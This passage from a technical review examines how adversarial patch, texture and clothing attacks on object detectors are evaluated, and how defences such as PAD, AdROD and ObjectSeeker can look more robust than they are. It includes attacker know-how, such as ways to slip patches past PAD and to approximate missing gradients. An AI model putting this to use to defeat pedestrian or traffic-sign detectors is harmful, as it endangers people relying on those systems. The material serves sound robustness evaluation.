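
Adversarial training can also cause gradient masking if the training attack is weak. The model may develop misleading gradients near clean images, which defeat a one-step attack even though patterns further from those images still fool the model. This is a particular concern for detectors, because developers often train them with few attack steps to save computation. So even when the attacker can compute the gradients, the evaluator has to check that they are useful for finding attacks.

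Li and colleagues made one such check by training three detectors with PBCAT, optimising an AdvPatch pattern on each, and testing every pattern on all three. The table gives AP50 for people in per cent.

| Patch made on | Faster R-CNN attacked | FCOS attacked | DN-DETR attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.6 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| FCOS | 80.7 | 58.0 | 59.9 |
| DN-DETR | 83.1 | 79.3 | 56.3 |

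The lowest score in each column comes from the patch made on that same detector, so all three detectors pass. The margin over the best transferred patch is large for FCOS, at 21 points of AP50, but only three or four points for Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR. The small margins are less reassuring because a white-box attack with a poor optimiser could still slightly outperform the transferred patches.

An evaluator should probably also include patches made on other adversarially trained models, because a transfer check that uses only undefended models may be too easy to pass. Li and colleagues made T-SEA patches on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, and these had little effect on the PBCAT-trained one, which also scored 86.3% against GNAP patches made the same way. Patches from the other PBCAT-trained detectors did more damage, though the comparison is rough because the attacks differ.

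Li and colleagues also found that, under AdvPatch, FCOS scored 24 points lower after AdvOD training than after ordinary training. AdvOD may have made FCOS more vulnerable to patches, or the attack on the ordinary model may have been poorly optimised. The same check, running the AdvOD patch on the ordinary model, would help settle this. If the patch lowered the ordinary model's score well below 53.9%, the original attack was too weak.

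Adding another defence to adversarial training makes the evaluation even harder. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* combines adversarial training with a step that separates the image into frequency components. In tests on ImageNet classifiers with patches covering 10% of the image, the combination resisted targeted attacks better than adversarial training alone for every target class. An evaluator can credit such a gain to real robustness only after optimising the patch through both the added step and the trained model.

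### Ten defences without adversarial training

Li and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on ten other defences, each applied to Faster R-CNN. The table gives AP50 for people, in per cent.

| Defence | What it does | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | Finds patches by their high entropy, a measure of disorder | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
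| SAC | Finds patches with a segmentation network and blanks them out | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| FNC | Clips unusually strong features inside the detector | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| APE | Suppresses features typical of patches | 47.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches with a separate detector | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| EPGF | Masks suspicious areas | 43.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| AD-YOLO | Adds "patch" as a class to detect | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
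| PatchZero | Paints over the pixels of the patch | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| LGS | Smooths sharp changes between pixels | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame around the image | 19.3 | 2.2 | 5.8 |

None of the ten defenses scored above 6% against either texture. Most of them work by finding or suppressing a small patch, so they weren't designed for a pattern that covers a whole outfit. AdvPatch is the fairer test, and most of them helped somewhat against it, though PBCAT did better than all of them.

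Li and colleagues call SAC the best of these defences against AdvPatch, but in their table Jedi scores 64.4% and SAC 57.1%. They may have overlooked Jedi, or discounted it because they ran it from Matlab code, which is hard to connect to the software that computes a detector's gradients. If the attack could not use gradients through Jedi, Jedi's score is less trustworthy than SAC's. PBCAT still leads under either explanation.

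LGS and UDF did worse than no defence. UDF also lowered accuracy on clean photographs to 69.1%, which explains part of its result, but LGS scored 95.9% on clean photographs. Perhaps smoothing helped the attacker find a better patch. If so, the attack on the undefended detector could have been stronger, and that detector's score of 37.3% is too high.

SAC shows how much the details of an adaptive attack matter. *Segment and Complete* (2021), the paper that introduced SAC, reports that the defence detects and removes patches even under strong adaptive attacks. Those attacks used 100 by 100 pixel square patches made with PGD. Zheng and colleagues reused the paper's adaptive attack and found that it bypassed SAC easily. They tested patches on people, so the difference may come from the patches or from how well each group optimised them. Either way, the fact that a defence's developer ran an adaptive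 attack isn't enough reason to rely on the defence.

Later attacks have also got past some of these defences. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes a printed attack on pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure. NAPGuard, which detects sharp, high-frequency features, flagged the pattern in only one of 525 real-world images. The attack avoids producing spikes in those features by placing the seams of its pattern where the detector's features are least sensitive. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one physical outfit defeated several defences, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need a new pattern for each one.

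### Is PAD robust or just hard to attack?

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the defences in APDE and concluded that PAD stayed relatively robust, but that conclusion depends on how they attacked PAD.

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, designed the defence around two properties that they expect every patch to have. A patch's content is unrelated to its surroundings, and its image quality differs from theirs because it has a different source. PAD looks for both and removes the patch as follows:

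1. It slides a window over the image and computes how much information each window gives about its four neighbours. A low value suggests that something unrelated is there.
2. It compresses the image again at several JPEG quality settings and measures how much each area changes. A patch that came from another source tends to change by a different amount.
3. It combines the two maps with equal weight, keeps roughly the most suspicious fifth of the pixels, and removes isolated specks.
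4. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, divides the image into regions. PAD blacks out each region that is at least half covered by suspicious pixels.

For most patch detectors, Zheng and colleagues added the defence's output to the attacker's loss, so that the patch was optimised to evade the defence as well as hide the person from the object detector. They could not compute gradients through PAD, so they instead constrained the patch to match its surroundings in content and appearance, which should weaken both of the clues PAD uses to find patches.

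There is a reasonable case that PAD is robust. A patch that blends into a shirt has less freedom to fool the detector, so an attacker may have to choose between avoiding PAD and hiding the person. Zheng and colleagues make this argument about Jedi, which detects high entropy, and Zmask, which detects unusually strong internal features. When an attacker suppresses those properties, the patch loses much of its effect. If the properties PAD detects are equally hard to avoid, better gradients wouldn't help the attacker much.

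But the attack did not really test this, because matching the surroundings is only a rough substitute for PAD's own calculation. PAD could still flag a patch that satisfies the constraint, or the constraint could weaken the patch far more than necessary. Zheng and colleagues themselves attribute PAD's result partly to SAM's complexity, which makes the gradients difficult to optimise, and this is close to the definition of an obfuscated gradient.

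The missing gradients are only a practical obstacle. SAM is a neural network, so it has gradients. The JPEG rounding, the thresholds and the choice of regions are harder to differentiate, but attackers have used BPDA on steps like these since 2018. Time is a bigger problem. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so 1,000 attack steps on one image would take more than eight hours, and a universal patch needs many images. This slowness protects PAD more from researchers with small budgets than from determined attackers, who could build a faster imitation.

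PAD's final step may also be vulnerable to attacks that need no gradients. An attacker could blur the edge of the patch so that SAM merges it with the shirt. If less than half of the merged region looks suspicious, PAD leaves the patch in place. The attacker could also make the entire outfit look suspicious, so that PAD blacks out the person and hides them from the detector. This second weakness is probably real, because Zheng and colleagues saw PAD mistake people for patches in their tests with printed patterns.

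Attacks that weren't designed to evade PAD sometimes beat it anyway. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD with patches made on YOLOv2. PAD lowered the attack's success rate on three of five datasets but raised it on the other two, from 38.4% to 50.7% and from 43.1% to 48.4%. In high-resolution images, PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and it sometimes marked buildings behind the pedestrians instead.

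Jing and colleagues tested PAD on many patches but did not report an adaptive attack, so it is fairer to call PAD's robustness to such attacks untested than established.

### Randomness and diffusion models

Zheng and colleagues also found that DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model to find and repair patches, suffered less from adaptive attacks than NutNet. They attribute this to the diffusion model's randomness, which makes the attacker's optimisation harder. Randomness can be a real defence, but it can also merely increase the computation the attack needs. The result is also harder to interpret because DIFFender's public code was incomplete and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild part of it.

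DiffPure is a reason to be cautious about reported robustness. It cleans images for a classifier by adding noise and then removing it over dozens of diffusion steps. Its developers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. A later evaluation measured 45.83%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

*ADBM* (2024) explains that DiffPure's developers first evaluated it with an approximate gradient, because computing the gradient through every diffusion step takes a lot of memory. Other researchers later found the approximation flawed. One group then used a better approximation, and another obtained the full gradient by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes longer. *ADBM* argues that even these attacks were insufficient, and that testing a random defence requires enough attack steps and enough random samples per step.

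*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how misleading a failed attack can be. The paper first trained a simpler network to imitate a diffusion defence and attacked that, without success. It then weakened the defence to nine diffusion steps so that it could compute the full gradient. After 100 PGD steps, estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. The weakened defence was probably easier to beat than the original, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the first attack alone gave no indication of how vulnerable such a defence could be.

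The second attack handled only 16 images a day on an A100, a powerful data-centre graphics card. A universal patch for a detector would need gradients computed repeatedly from hundreds of photographs. That much computation makes it hard to evaluate defences like DIFFender and Ma and colleagues' DISPATCH. A researcher who can't run a full attack should say so instead of reporting a high score as robustness.

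### AdROD's puzzling result

Wu and colleagues' AdROD uses randomness in a different way, to create fresh detectors for every video frame. A small generator network turns a random vector into changes to the weights of an ordinary YOLO detector. For a layer with weights $\Theta$, the new weights are

$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that the generator produces. Because they are thin, the generator needs about 10 million parameters instead of the 635 million it would need to produce all the weights. The same random vector also decides how to shuffle the pixels within each 4 by 4 block of the image, with a different order for each colour. During training, each new detector learns to read images shuffled in its own way, while a patch made for ordinary images gets scrambled.

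Both parts of the defense, changing the weights and shuffling the pixels, are necessary. The SysAdv patch hid stop signs from the undefended detector 72.8% of the time. Changing only the weights lowered this to 61.3%, shuffling only the pixels to 49.8%, and doing both to 19.5%. Wu and colleagues trained the system on clean images, so it did not learn to resist any particular patch.

Ten detectors also produce more false boxes than one. AdROD's continuous mode therefore accepts a low-confidence box only if the detectors disagree about it more than about almost anything else in the frame. A real object under attack tends to cause such disagreement because the patch fools only some of the detectors. AdROD then combines its results with the ordinary detector's. On clean COCO images, AdROD's AP50, averaged over classes, was 54.1%, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary detector.

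For the adaptive attack, Wu and colleagues lowered the average confidence of the ordinary detector and a group of simulated AdROD detectors. They varied the size of the group and what the attacker knew. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| What the attacker knows | Undefended, 2 simulated | Undefended, 10 simulated | AdROD, 2 simulated | AdROD, 10 simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
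| Ordinary detector only (no simulation) | 72.8 | 72.8 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Also some past AdROD weights | 62.5 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 18.4 |
| Also the generator, but no past weights | 62.1 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 15.3 |
| All of these | 62.8 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 16.9 |

An attacker who simulated ten detectors and knew everything except the random numbers succeeded 16.9% of the time, compared with 19.5% for an attacker who ignored the defence.

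Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of strength. With more simulated detectors, the attacker has to find one patch that fools all of them, which is harder and may be impossible. Two simulated detectors may be too few to represent AdROD properly, yet leave the attacker enough freedom to find a patch that works on some of its versions.

The alternative is that the attack was poorly optimised. Knowing more can't make an attacker worse off, because they could still use any patch made without that knowledge. A fully informed attacker's best success rate must therefore be at least 25.7%, the highest in the table, rather than 16.9%.

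The results on the undefended detector support the same conclusion. Its confidence was part of the attacker's loss, but success against it fell from 72.8% to 23.4% when the attacker simulated ten detectors instead of two. Some of this fall may be due to weighting. If every detector in the average counts equally, the undefended detector's share of the loss drops from a third to an eleventh. But that should have helped the attacker against AdROD, because AdROD's own detectors then made up more of the loss. Simulating ten detectors at each step should also have given a less noisy estimate of the average the attacker was trying to lower. Success against AdROD fell anyway.

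Wu and colleagues tried another attack that added a loss term to make the simulated detectors agree with one another, so that AdROD wouldn't notice any disagreement. It did worse at every setting. The added term can work against hiding the stop sign, because the detectors also agree when they all see the sign clearly. Tramèr and colleagues' advice to keep the loss simple applies here.

A few more experiments could distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack. The attacker could start from the patch that succeeds 72.8% of the time on the undefended detector, run for many more steps, and plot success against the number of simulated detectors. If success still levelled off at around 25%, AdROD would look strong. Until someone runs these experiments, 25.7%, rather than 16.9%, is the figure to quote for its adaptive robustness.

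### Defences with proofs

Only a proof can rule out a better attack than the ones tried. A certified defence includes a procedure that checks, for each object in a test image, whether any attack within the threat model could hide it. The share of objects that pass is a lower bound on robustness.

ObjectSeeker, by Xiang and colleagues, masks parts of the image because a covered patch can't influence the detector. By default, it draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out each side in turn and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, which makes 120 masked images in total. Wherever a small patch is, some of the masks will cover it completely, and the detector may still find the object from what remains.

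The same object may be detected in many of the masked images, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicate boxes without letting the attacker exploit this step. It runs the detector on the original image too, and discards a box from a masked image only if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it. It then merges the remaining boxes that overlap.

The proof relies on this rule. Suppose a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, with a patch on the chest. A mask hides the top half of the image, and the detector finds the legs in a box of 100 by 100 pixels. The attacker can't change this box because the patch is behind the mask. They might create a false box in the original image to get it discarded, but that box would have to cover more than 60% of the legs. In general, the final output is certain to include a box that covers more than this share of the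 object:

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}=\frac{0.6\times 10{,}000-0}{20{,}000}=0.3$$

Here $b_m$ is the box from the masked image, $b_{gt}$ is the true box, vertical bars denote area, and $\tau$ is the 60% threshold. The subtracted term is the area of $b_m$ outside the person, which is zero in this example. The certification procedure repeats this check for every allowed patch position, and the object passes only if, for each position, some mask gives a good enough box.

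The guarantee covers attackers who know the defence completely, but only if they use one patch of a stated size to hide an object. By default, it also counts any overlap with the object as a detection. Even under these conditions, when a patch covering 1% of the image could overlap the object, Xiang and colleagues could certify less than a quarter of objects on PASCAL VOC, and 15.5% or 11.7% on COCO, depending on the detector. They set the detectors to find 80% of objects on clean VOC images and 60% on clean COCO images, so most of the objects found without an attack had no guarantee. Those objects are not necessarily vulnerable, since the procedure may fail to certify an object that is safe.

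Outside its threat model, ObjectSeeker can do worse than no defence. Jing and colleagues tested it on photographs in which nearly every visible pedestrian had a patch. With one natural-looking patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker scored 29.3%, compared with 64.9% for the undefended detector. The masks no longer removed every patch, so this result doesn't contradict ObjectSeeker's proof.

The defence also takes a lot of computation because it runs the detector on 120 masked images as well as the original. Wu and colleagues found that it took 96.6 times as long as the ordinary detector. Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per image with eight graphics cards and other optimisations. That is fast enough for video, but the hardware is expensive for a car. Defending against two patches would require applying masks in pairs, and 120 masks make more than 7,000 pairs.

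ObjectSeeker works with any detector, so a developer could use it with an adversarially trained one, but this probably wouldn't improve the guarantee. The proof depends only on what the detector finds in masked images where the patch is hidden, so resistance to patches doesn't help, and any loss of clean accuracy could mean that fewer objects get the guarantee. The combination also wouldn't give a useful guarantee against adversarial clothing, because a mask that hides the whole outfit also hides most of the person.

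## How can a test make a trained detector look more robust than it is?

A detector can score well on a static set of attacked images even if a new attack would defeat it. Testers may reuse existing images because attacking each newly trained detector afresh can take hours or days of computation. Scores can also be too high because a software change breaks the attack, or because the test patterns resemble the training patterns. Comparing a new method with a weak baseline can also make it look better than it is. Fairly simple control experiments can expose all of these errors.

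### Attacks made for the old weights

Winter and colleagues fine-tuned copies of COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models on attacked photographs from PASCAL VOC, then tested each copy on attacked photographs from the VOC test set. The attacks alter the whole image digitally. OSFD distorts the features the detector relies on most, which causes errors of every kind. EBAD and CAA make the detector mislabel objects, and PhantomSponges adds the same pattern to every image to create false detections.

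The table gives YOLOv3's mAP in per cent. The number after EBAD is the largest change to any pixel value, out of 255.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | CAA | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.8 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
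| EBAD 10 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 38.1 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on OSFD images raised mAP under OSFD from 6.6% to 69.1%, which is suspiciously good because it is just four points below the same model's score on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu trained a Faster R-CNN from a robust backbone, and it fell from 69.7% to 32.2% on VOC when they attacked it directly with changes of about the same size. The OSFD-trained Faster R-CNN fell only from 74.5% to 67.4%. The attacks differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that nobody attacked the OSFD-trained detector directly.

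The paper says that the trained detectors faced "the same set of attacks" as the undefended ones, and it doesn't mention remaking any test images. The phrase could mean either reusing the stored images or running the same methods again on each trained model, but the scores suggest that the images were reused. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scored slightly higher under the weaker EBAD attack than on clean images, and the model trained on EBAD 50 scored 1.3 points higher. An attacker who could see the trained model would never raise its score, because they could always leave the image unchanged. These models had trained only on attacked images, so the stored test images may have resembled their training images more than clean ones did.

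Fine-tuning only on clean images raised the model's mAP under the weaker EBAD attack from 22.0% to 48.7%. Training on EBAD images raised mAP to 70.1%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from fine-tuning alone.

Winter and colleagues attribute this to a smaller domain gap, since the original detector had learned from COCO photographs and fine-tuning made it better suited to VOC ones. They point out that the detector improved mostly at naming objects correctly rather than at finding them. But EBAD mainly causes wrong labels, so any weakening of the attack would also improve naming more than finding.

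The rival explanation is that the stored attacks no longer fit the model. EBAD adjusts an image until it fools a particular set of weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights. Two results favour this explanation. First, fine-tuning on clean images left YOLOv3's clean mAP at 75.8%, although a smaller domain gap should have raised it. Faster R-CNN's rose by only 1.1 points. Second, the attacks that weakened were also the ones that transfer poorly between detectors. At a budget of 30 levels, EBAD images made on YOLOv3 cut YOLOv3's mAP by 75% but FCOS's by only 39%. OSFD images made on YOLOv3 cut both by more than 90%, and clean fine-tuning barely weakened them.

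Both explanations may be partly right. Someone could separate them by remaking the EBAD images for the model fine-tuned on clean photographs. If the model's mAP fell back to about 22%, most of the gain would have come from outdated attacks. If it stayed near 49%, the model would have become harder to attack.

The OSFD result needs the same check. Clean fine-tuning raised mAP under OSFD by less than two points, so a small shift in the weights does not explain the jump to 69.1%. The trained model clearly learned something about OSFD images, but it may have learned to resist any attack of that size or only to cope with the distortions that OSFD produces on the original YOLOv3. A new OSFD attack on the trained weights would show which it learned.

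Adversarial training can teach a detector to resist one attack but not others. PhantomSponges adds the same pattern to every image, so a model can be trained and tested on the same pattern. Training on it raised mAP under PhantomSponges from 63.7% to 73.0%, almost the clean score, but the trained model still scored only 27.3% under a different attack, OSFD.

Researchers might avoid remaking the images because it takes so long. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image on the graphics card Winter and colleagues used, and the VOC test set has about 5,000 images, so one trained model would take about 60 hours. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 in 24 ways, so OSFD alone would take about 60 days of computation. A random sample of 500 images would take about six hours per model and would be enough to reveal a large error. Researchers could run this smaller test on only the best few models.

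Static test sets are just as misleading for patches. Against T-SEA patches that Li and colleagues made on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, PBCAT training appeared to raise AP50 by 59 points, from 31.7%. Against AdvPatch patterns optimised separately on each model, the gain was only 40 points. The two attacks differ, so not all of the gap comes from reusing patches.

### Do mixtures of attacks train better detectors?

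Based on these tests, Winter and colleagues mainly recommend training on strong attacks with different aims. YOLOv3 scored 53.5% under the strongest EBAD attack when trained only on OSFD, and 49.4% under OSFD when trained only on that EBAD attack. When trained on three parts OSFD to one part EBAD, it scored 64.8% and 68.9%, respectively. Training Faster R-CNN on a mixture instead of OSFD alone also raised its score under the strongest EBAD attack, from 51.5% to 62.1%, and lowered its score under OSFD by less than two points.

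However, the mixture contains the attack it was supposed to help against. Adding EBAD images to OSFD training raised mAP under EBAD by 11 points. Adding CAA images instead, in the same proportion, raised it by only 5, although CAA also causes wrong labels. In the reverse test, adding EBAD images raised mAP under CAA by 4.5 points. So about 5 points is a better estimate of how much a mixture helps against a related attack it doesn't contain, and even that estimate is based on images that were probably made for the original model.

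They also recommend training only on attacked images. When they cut the attacked share of a CAA training set from 100% to 25%, clean mAP rose by 2 points and mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%. But that drop is extreme; with OSFD training, the same cut lowered mAP under OSFD only from 69.1% to 64.1%. Differences of a point or two in clean mAP between these models may also be chance, since the model trained on half OSFD and half clean images scored 71.8% on clean photographs, lower than the one trained on OSFD images alone.

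To test the recommendation properly, an evaluator could leave each attack out of the training mixture in turn, then run the omitted attack afresh against every trained model.

### Attacks that fail when the software changes

Some attacks depend so closely on one piece of software that they barely work anywhere else. If a test runs such an attack on different software, a detector can pass without any defence.

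TOG is an older attack that follows the gradients of the detector's loss. Winter and colleagues tested it on two implementations of YOLOv3, one from TOG's own code and one from MMDetection, a widely used detector library. Neither had been trained to resist attacks.

| TOG version | TOG's YOLOv3 | MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Any error | 1.9 | 59.5 |
| Missed objects | 17.2 | 66.9 |
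| False objects | 37.1 | 68.2 |
| Wrong labels (least likely class) | 16.4 | 69.7 |

Before any adversarial training, the MMDetection model already scores 59.5% on these images, compared with 1.9% for TOG's own model. Someone who adversarially trained the MMDetection model and compared its score with the published result for TOG's attacked model would credit the training with nearly 58 points that came from switching implementations.

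A similar thing happened with AFOG, a recent attack designed for transformer detectors. It resizes each photograph to the detector's input size and then changes the pixels. With changes of up to 30 levels, it lowered DETR's mAP from about 80% to 13.2%. When Winter and colleagues resized the attacked images back to their original dimensions, mAP recovered to 66.6%. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which presumably destroyed most of the attack's pattern.

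It is normal to store attacked images at their original size, particularly when building a test set for others to use, but here it would have removed most of the attack. The recovery is weak evidence of DETR's robustness, because an attacker who knew about the resizing could include it in the optimisation. Resizing has usable gradients, so the attacker would not need an approximation like BPDA.

Winter and colleagues left both attacks out of their main comparison because of these failures, which was sensible for a study of attacks that transfer between detectors. An evaluator testing whether one particular detector is robust can still use TOG or AFOG, as long as they run the attack on that detector with its full preprocessing.

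The control is to run the undefended detector on the same files and in the same software as the defended one. If its score doesn't fall roughly as far as the attack's original paper reported, the attack isn't working and the test can't measure a defence. It also helps to train a second ordinary detector with a different random seed and test it on the stored images. If it also resists the attack, the resistance doesn't come from adversarial training.

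An architecture can also look robust because every attack in the test was made on other models. DINO, a recent transformer detector, lost less than 5% of its mAP under EBAD and CAA images made on older detectors. The most damaging attack was OSFD run on a Mask R-CNN, which cut DINO's mAP by 40%, compared with 27% when OSFD was run on YOLOv3. That Mask R-CNN was the only source model that, like DINO, had a Swin transformer backbone. Since DINO did worse when the source model was more similar to it, an attack on DINO itself would probably do much more damage. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that DINO may look robust partly because it was not attacked directly.

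A test can make a detector look too robust if the test attack changes images less than the training attack did, even though both have the same stated strength. With its strength parameter set to 10, the EBAD attack changed pixels by at most 10 levels. At the same setting, the CAA attack changed the most altered pixel by 44 levels on average, because its parameter limits each step rather than the total change. A detector trained on CAA and tested on EBAD, both at strength 10, would have faced much larger changes in training than in the test. Testers can avoid this mismatch by measuring the changes in the finished images.

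### Tests that resemble the training data

A trained detector may do well on a test because it has learned to resist attacks in general, or because it recognises the kind of patch it trained on. If the test uses the same kind of patch on the same kind of object, the results can't show which.

For example, Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a detector on stop signs, and it resisted patches on stop signs but not on people. They also tested it on traffic lights and cars. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, so a lower number means a better defence.

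| Object | Patch | No defence | Trained on stop signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign | RP2 | 70.1 | 15.3 |
| Stop sign | FTE | 85.1 | 18.7 |
| Stop sign | SysAdv | 72.8 | 19.0 |
| Stop sign | Smooth SysAdv | 37.5 | 9.3 |
| Traffic light | Flush | 44.3 | 23.4 |
| Traffic light | Wide | 72.9 | 48.3 |
| Car | Fixed position | 91.3 | 61.4 |
| Car | Free position | 86.8 | 50.4 |
| Person | Rectangle | 68.5 | 67.6 |
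| Person | Square | 58.7 | 64.6 |

The protection partly carried over to traffic lights and cars. Training cut the attack's success rate by a third to a half on those objects, compared with about three quarters on stop signs. On people, the square patch succeeded more often against the trained detector, but this may be chance, since the test used only 426 photographs.

Clean accuracy does not reveal such gaps. Wu and colleagues also trained a detector on people carrying patches, and its mAP on clean COCO images was 53.9%, the same as that of the detector trained on stop signs. But it did far worse than that detector in an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign.

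The patches in the table were made using the undefended detector, so the good results on stop signs are weaker evidence than the bad results on people and cars. The 61% for cars shows that an attacker can succeed without knowing the trained weights.

An evaluator should keep some objects, patch designs and positions out of training and report the detector's scores on them separately to expose this kind of overfitting. Changing one of these at a time would also show what the detector had learned. Wu and colleagues changed the object and the patch together, so their results can't show which mattered more.

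Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an even narrower test in *DOEPatch*. Their attack optimises a patch against two or three detectors at once and automatically gives more weight to whichever still detects people. They pasted the finished patches onto 120 Inria photographs, added these to the original training data, and retrained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Each model trained on a single patch design.

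One YOLOv3 detector was trained on a patch made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, then tested with the same patch on other photographs. Training raised its average precision under the patch by 64.7 points. The original detector had scored about 29% under the patch in an earlier test, so the trained one must have scored roughly as high as the 92.2% it reached on clean images. A patch that does no harm at all suggests that the detector has learned that particular patch.

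The results on other patches were uneven. Under AdvPatch, the same model's score rose from 71.2% to 87.7%, which is encouraging because the patch wasn't in its training data. Under an AdvTexture patch, it rose only from 55.6% to 66.3%. Another YOLOv3, trained on a different DOEPatch design, scored 88.4% under the same AdvTexture patch, so the choice of a single training patch made a difference of 22 points.

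All three trained YOLOv3 models did worse than the original under UPC, a patch that looks very different from the DOEPatch designs. Tan and colleagues suggest that training made the detectors rely on features of the patches they had seen. They also point out that UPC did little damage to the original, which left little room for improvement.

They conclude that adversarial training can greatly improve robustness but is unstable against unknown attacks. Their experiment supports the claim about instability better than the claim about improvement, because they never optimised a new patch against a trained detector. Bayer and colleagues did this for YOLOv10, and after several rounds of training their new patches still did more damage than grey patches.

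Tan and colleagues also needed a control like the clean fine-tuning in the VOC experiments. Retraining raised YOLOv3's score on clean photographs from 89.3% to as much as 93.2%, perhaps because the added photographs came from the same collection as the test photographs. Retraining a model on the same 120 photographs without patches would show how much of the improvement under attack came from the photographs themselves.

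### Retraining on many patches

Training on a large collection of patches may help if training on one teaches a detector too little. Zheng and colleagues tested this with APDE, though they retrained defences that find and remove patches rather than the object detectors themselves. They trained on 60% of the images and tested on 40%. The training set excluded images with AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, two patches optimised to keep working when cloth bends.

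The table gives AP50 for people before and after retraining. The "familiar" column averages five attacks that were in the training set.

| Defence | Familiar attacks | AdvCloak (unseen) | AdvTshirt (unseen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 61.0 to 73.9 | 4.2 to 71.3 | 34.3 to 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 to 74.2 | 18.3 to 22.4 | 8.2 to 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 to 85.6 | 52.2 to 73.2 | 50.2 to 70.9 |

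Retrained SAC and Ad-YOLO perform about equally well against the familiar attacks, but SAC scores 27 to 49 points higher on the unseen patches. A test that used only the familiar attacks would miss this difference. Ad-YOLO seems to have learned the training patches without learning much about patches in general.

NAPGuard also scores 12 to 15 points lower on unseen patches, but this may not be overfitting. AdvTshirt was made only for YOLOv2, which finds fewer people than most of the other detectors even on clean images (82.2% AP50, compared with an average of 92.7% over all 11 detectors). If the column for familiar patches averages over all 11, a large part of NAPGuard's drop could come from the weaker detector. A fair comparison would use the same detector for both kinds of patch.

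Zheng and colleagues summarise the improvement as 15.09 points, the average over all 21 combinations of defence and attack, including those with the five attacks seen in training. Without SAC's 67-point gain against AdvCloak, the average would be 12.5. The average gain was larger on unseen patches (29 points) than on familiar ones (10 points). So the overall average doesn't exaggerate how well retraining generalised, but it hides Ad-YOLO's failure against AdvCloak.

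The choice of training patches also matters. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on APRICOT, the collection of appearing-attack patches, its AP50 fell from 52.2% to 43.9% under AdvCloak and from 50.2% to 41.3% under AdvTshirt. A test on more APRICOT images might not have revealed these drops.

The test may also overstate robustness because the 60:40 split appears to divide the 1,000 images for each patch rather than the patch designs. The same pattern would then appear in both the training and test sets, on different photographs. Holding out whole designs would test the familiar attacks better, and holding out whole attacks, as was done with AdvCloak, is stricter still. Even the unseen patches were made without knowledge of the retrained defences, so an adaptive attack could do more damage.

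### Unequal baselines

All the errors so far raise a detector's score. A poor baseline leaves the score alone but makes the improvement look larger.

In the PBCAT paper, Li and colleagues compare their method with two kinds of L-infinity training, AdvOD and Zhang and Wang's method. They started PBCAT and AdvOD from a robust backbone but trained Zhang and Wang's method without one. The table gives PBCAT's lead over each baseline in points of AP50.

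| Baseline | Robust backbone | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and Wang's method | No | 23.0 | 58.8 | 21.9 |
| AdvOD | Yes | 21.5 | 29.7 | 16.8 |

The inequality hardly matters for AdvPatch, where the two baselines scored almost the same. For AdvTexture, PBCAT's lead over Zhang and Wang's method is twice its lead over AdvOD. Some of the larger lead could come from the backbone, which Li, Chen and Hu had found was the main source of robustness to L-infinity attacks. Li and colleagues' main claim, a 29.7-point improvement, uses the fairer comparison with AdvOD.

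Comparing PBCAT with the weaker baseline can't show whether PBCAT's patches are better than Zhang and Wang's training attacks, because the backbone changed too. Leaving out the robust backbone is still reasonable because it reproduces Zhang and Wang's method as they published it, and a developer choosing between complete, published methods might want this comparison.

The backbone can't explain all of PBCAT's success. Training on square patches alone gave almost no protection against AdvTexture, apparently with the same robust backbone. A fair test of the two training methods would run each with an ordinary and a robust backbone, making four models:

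| | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone |
| --- | --- | --- |
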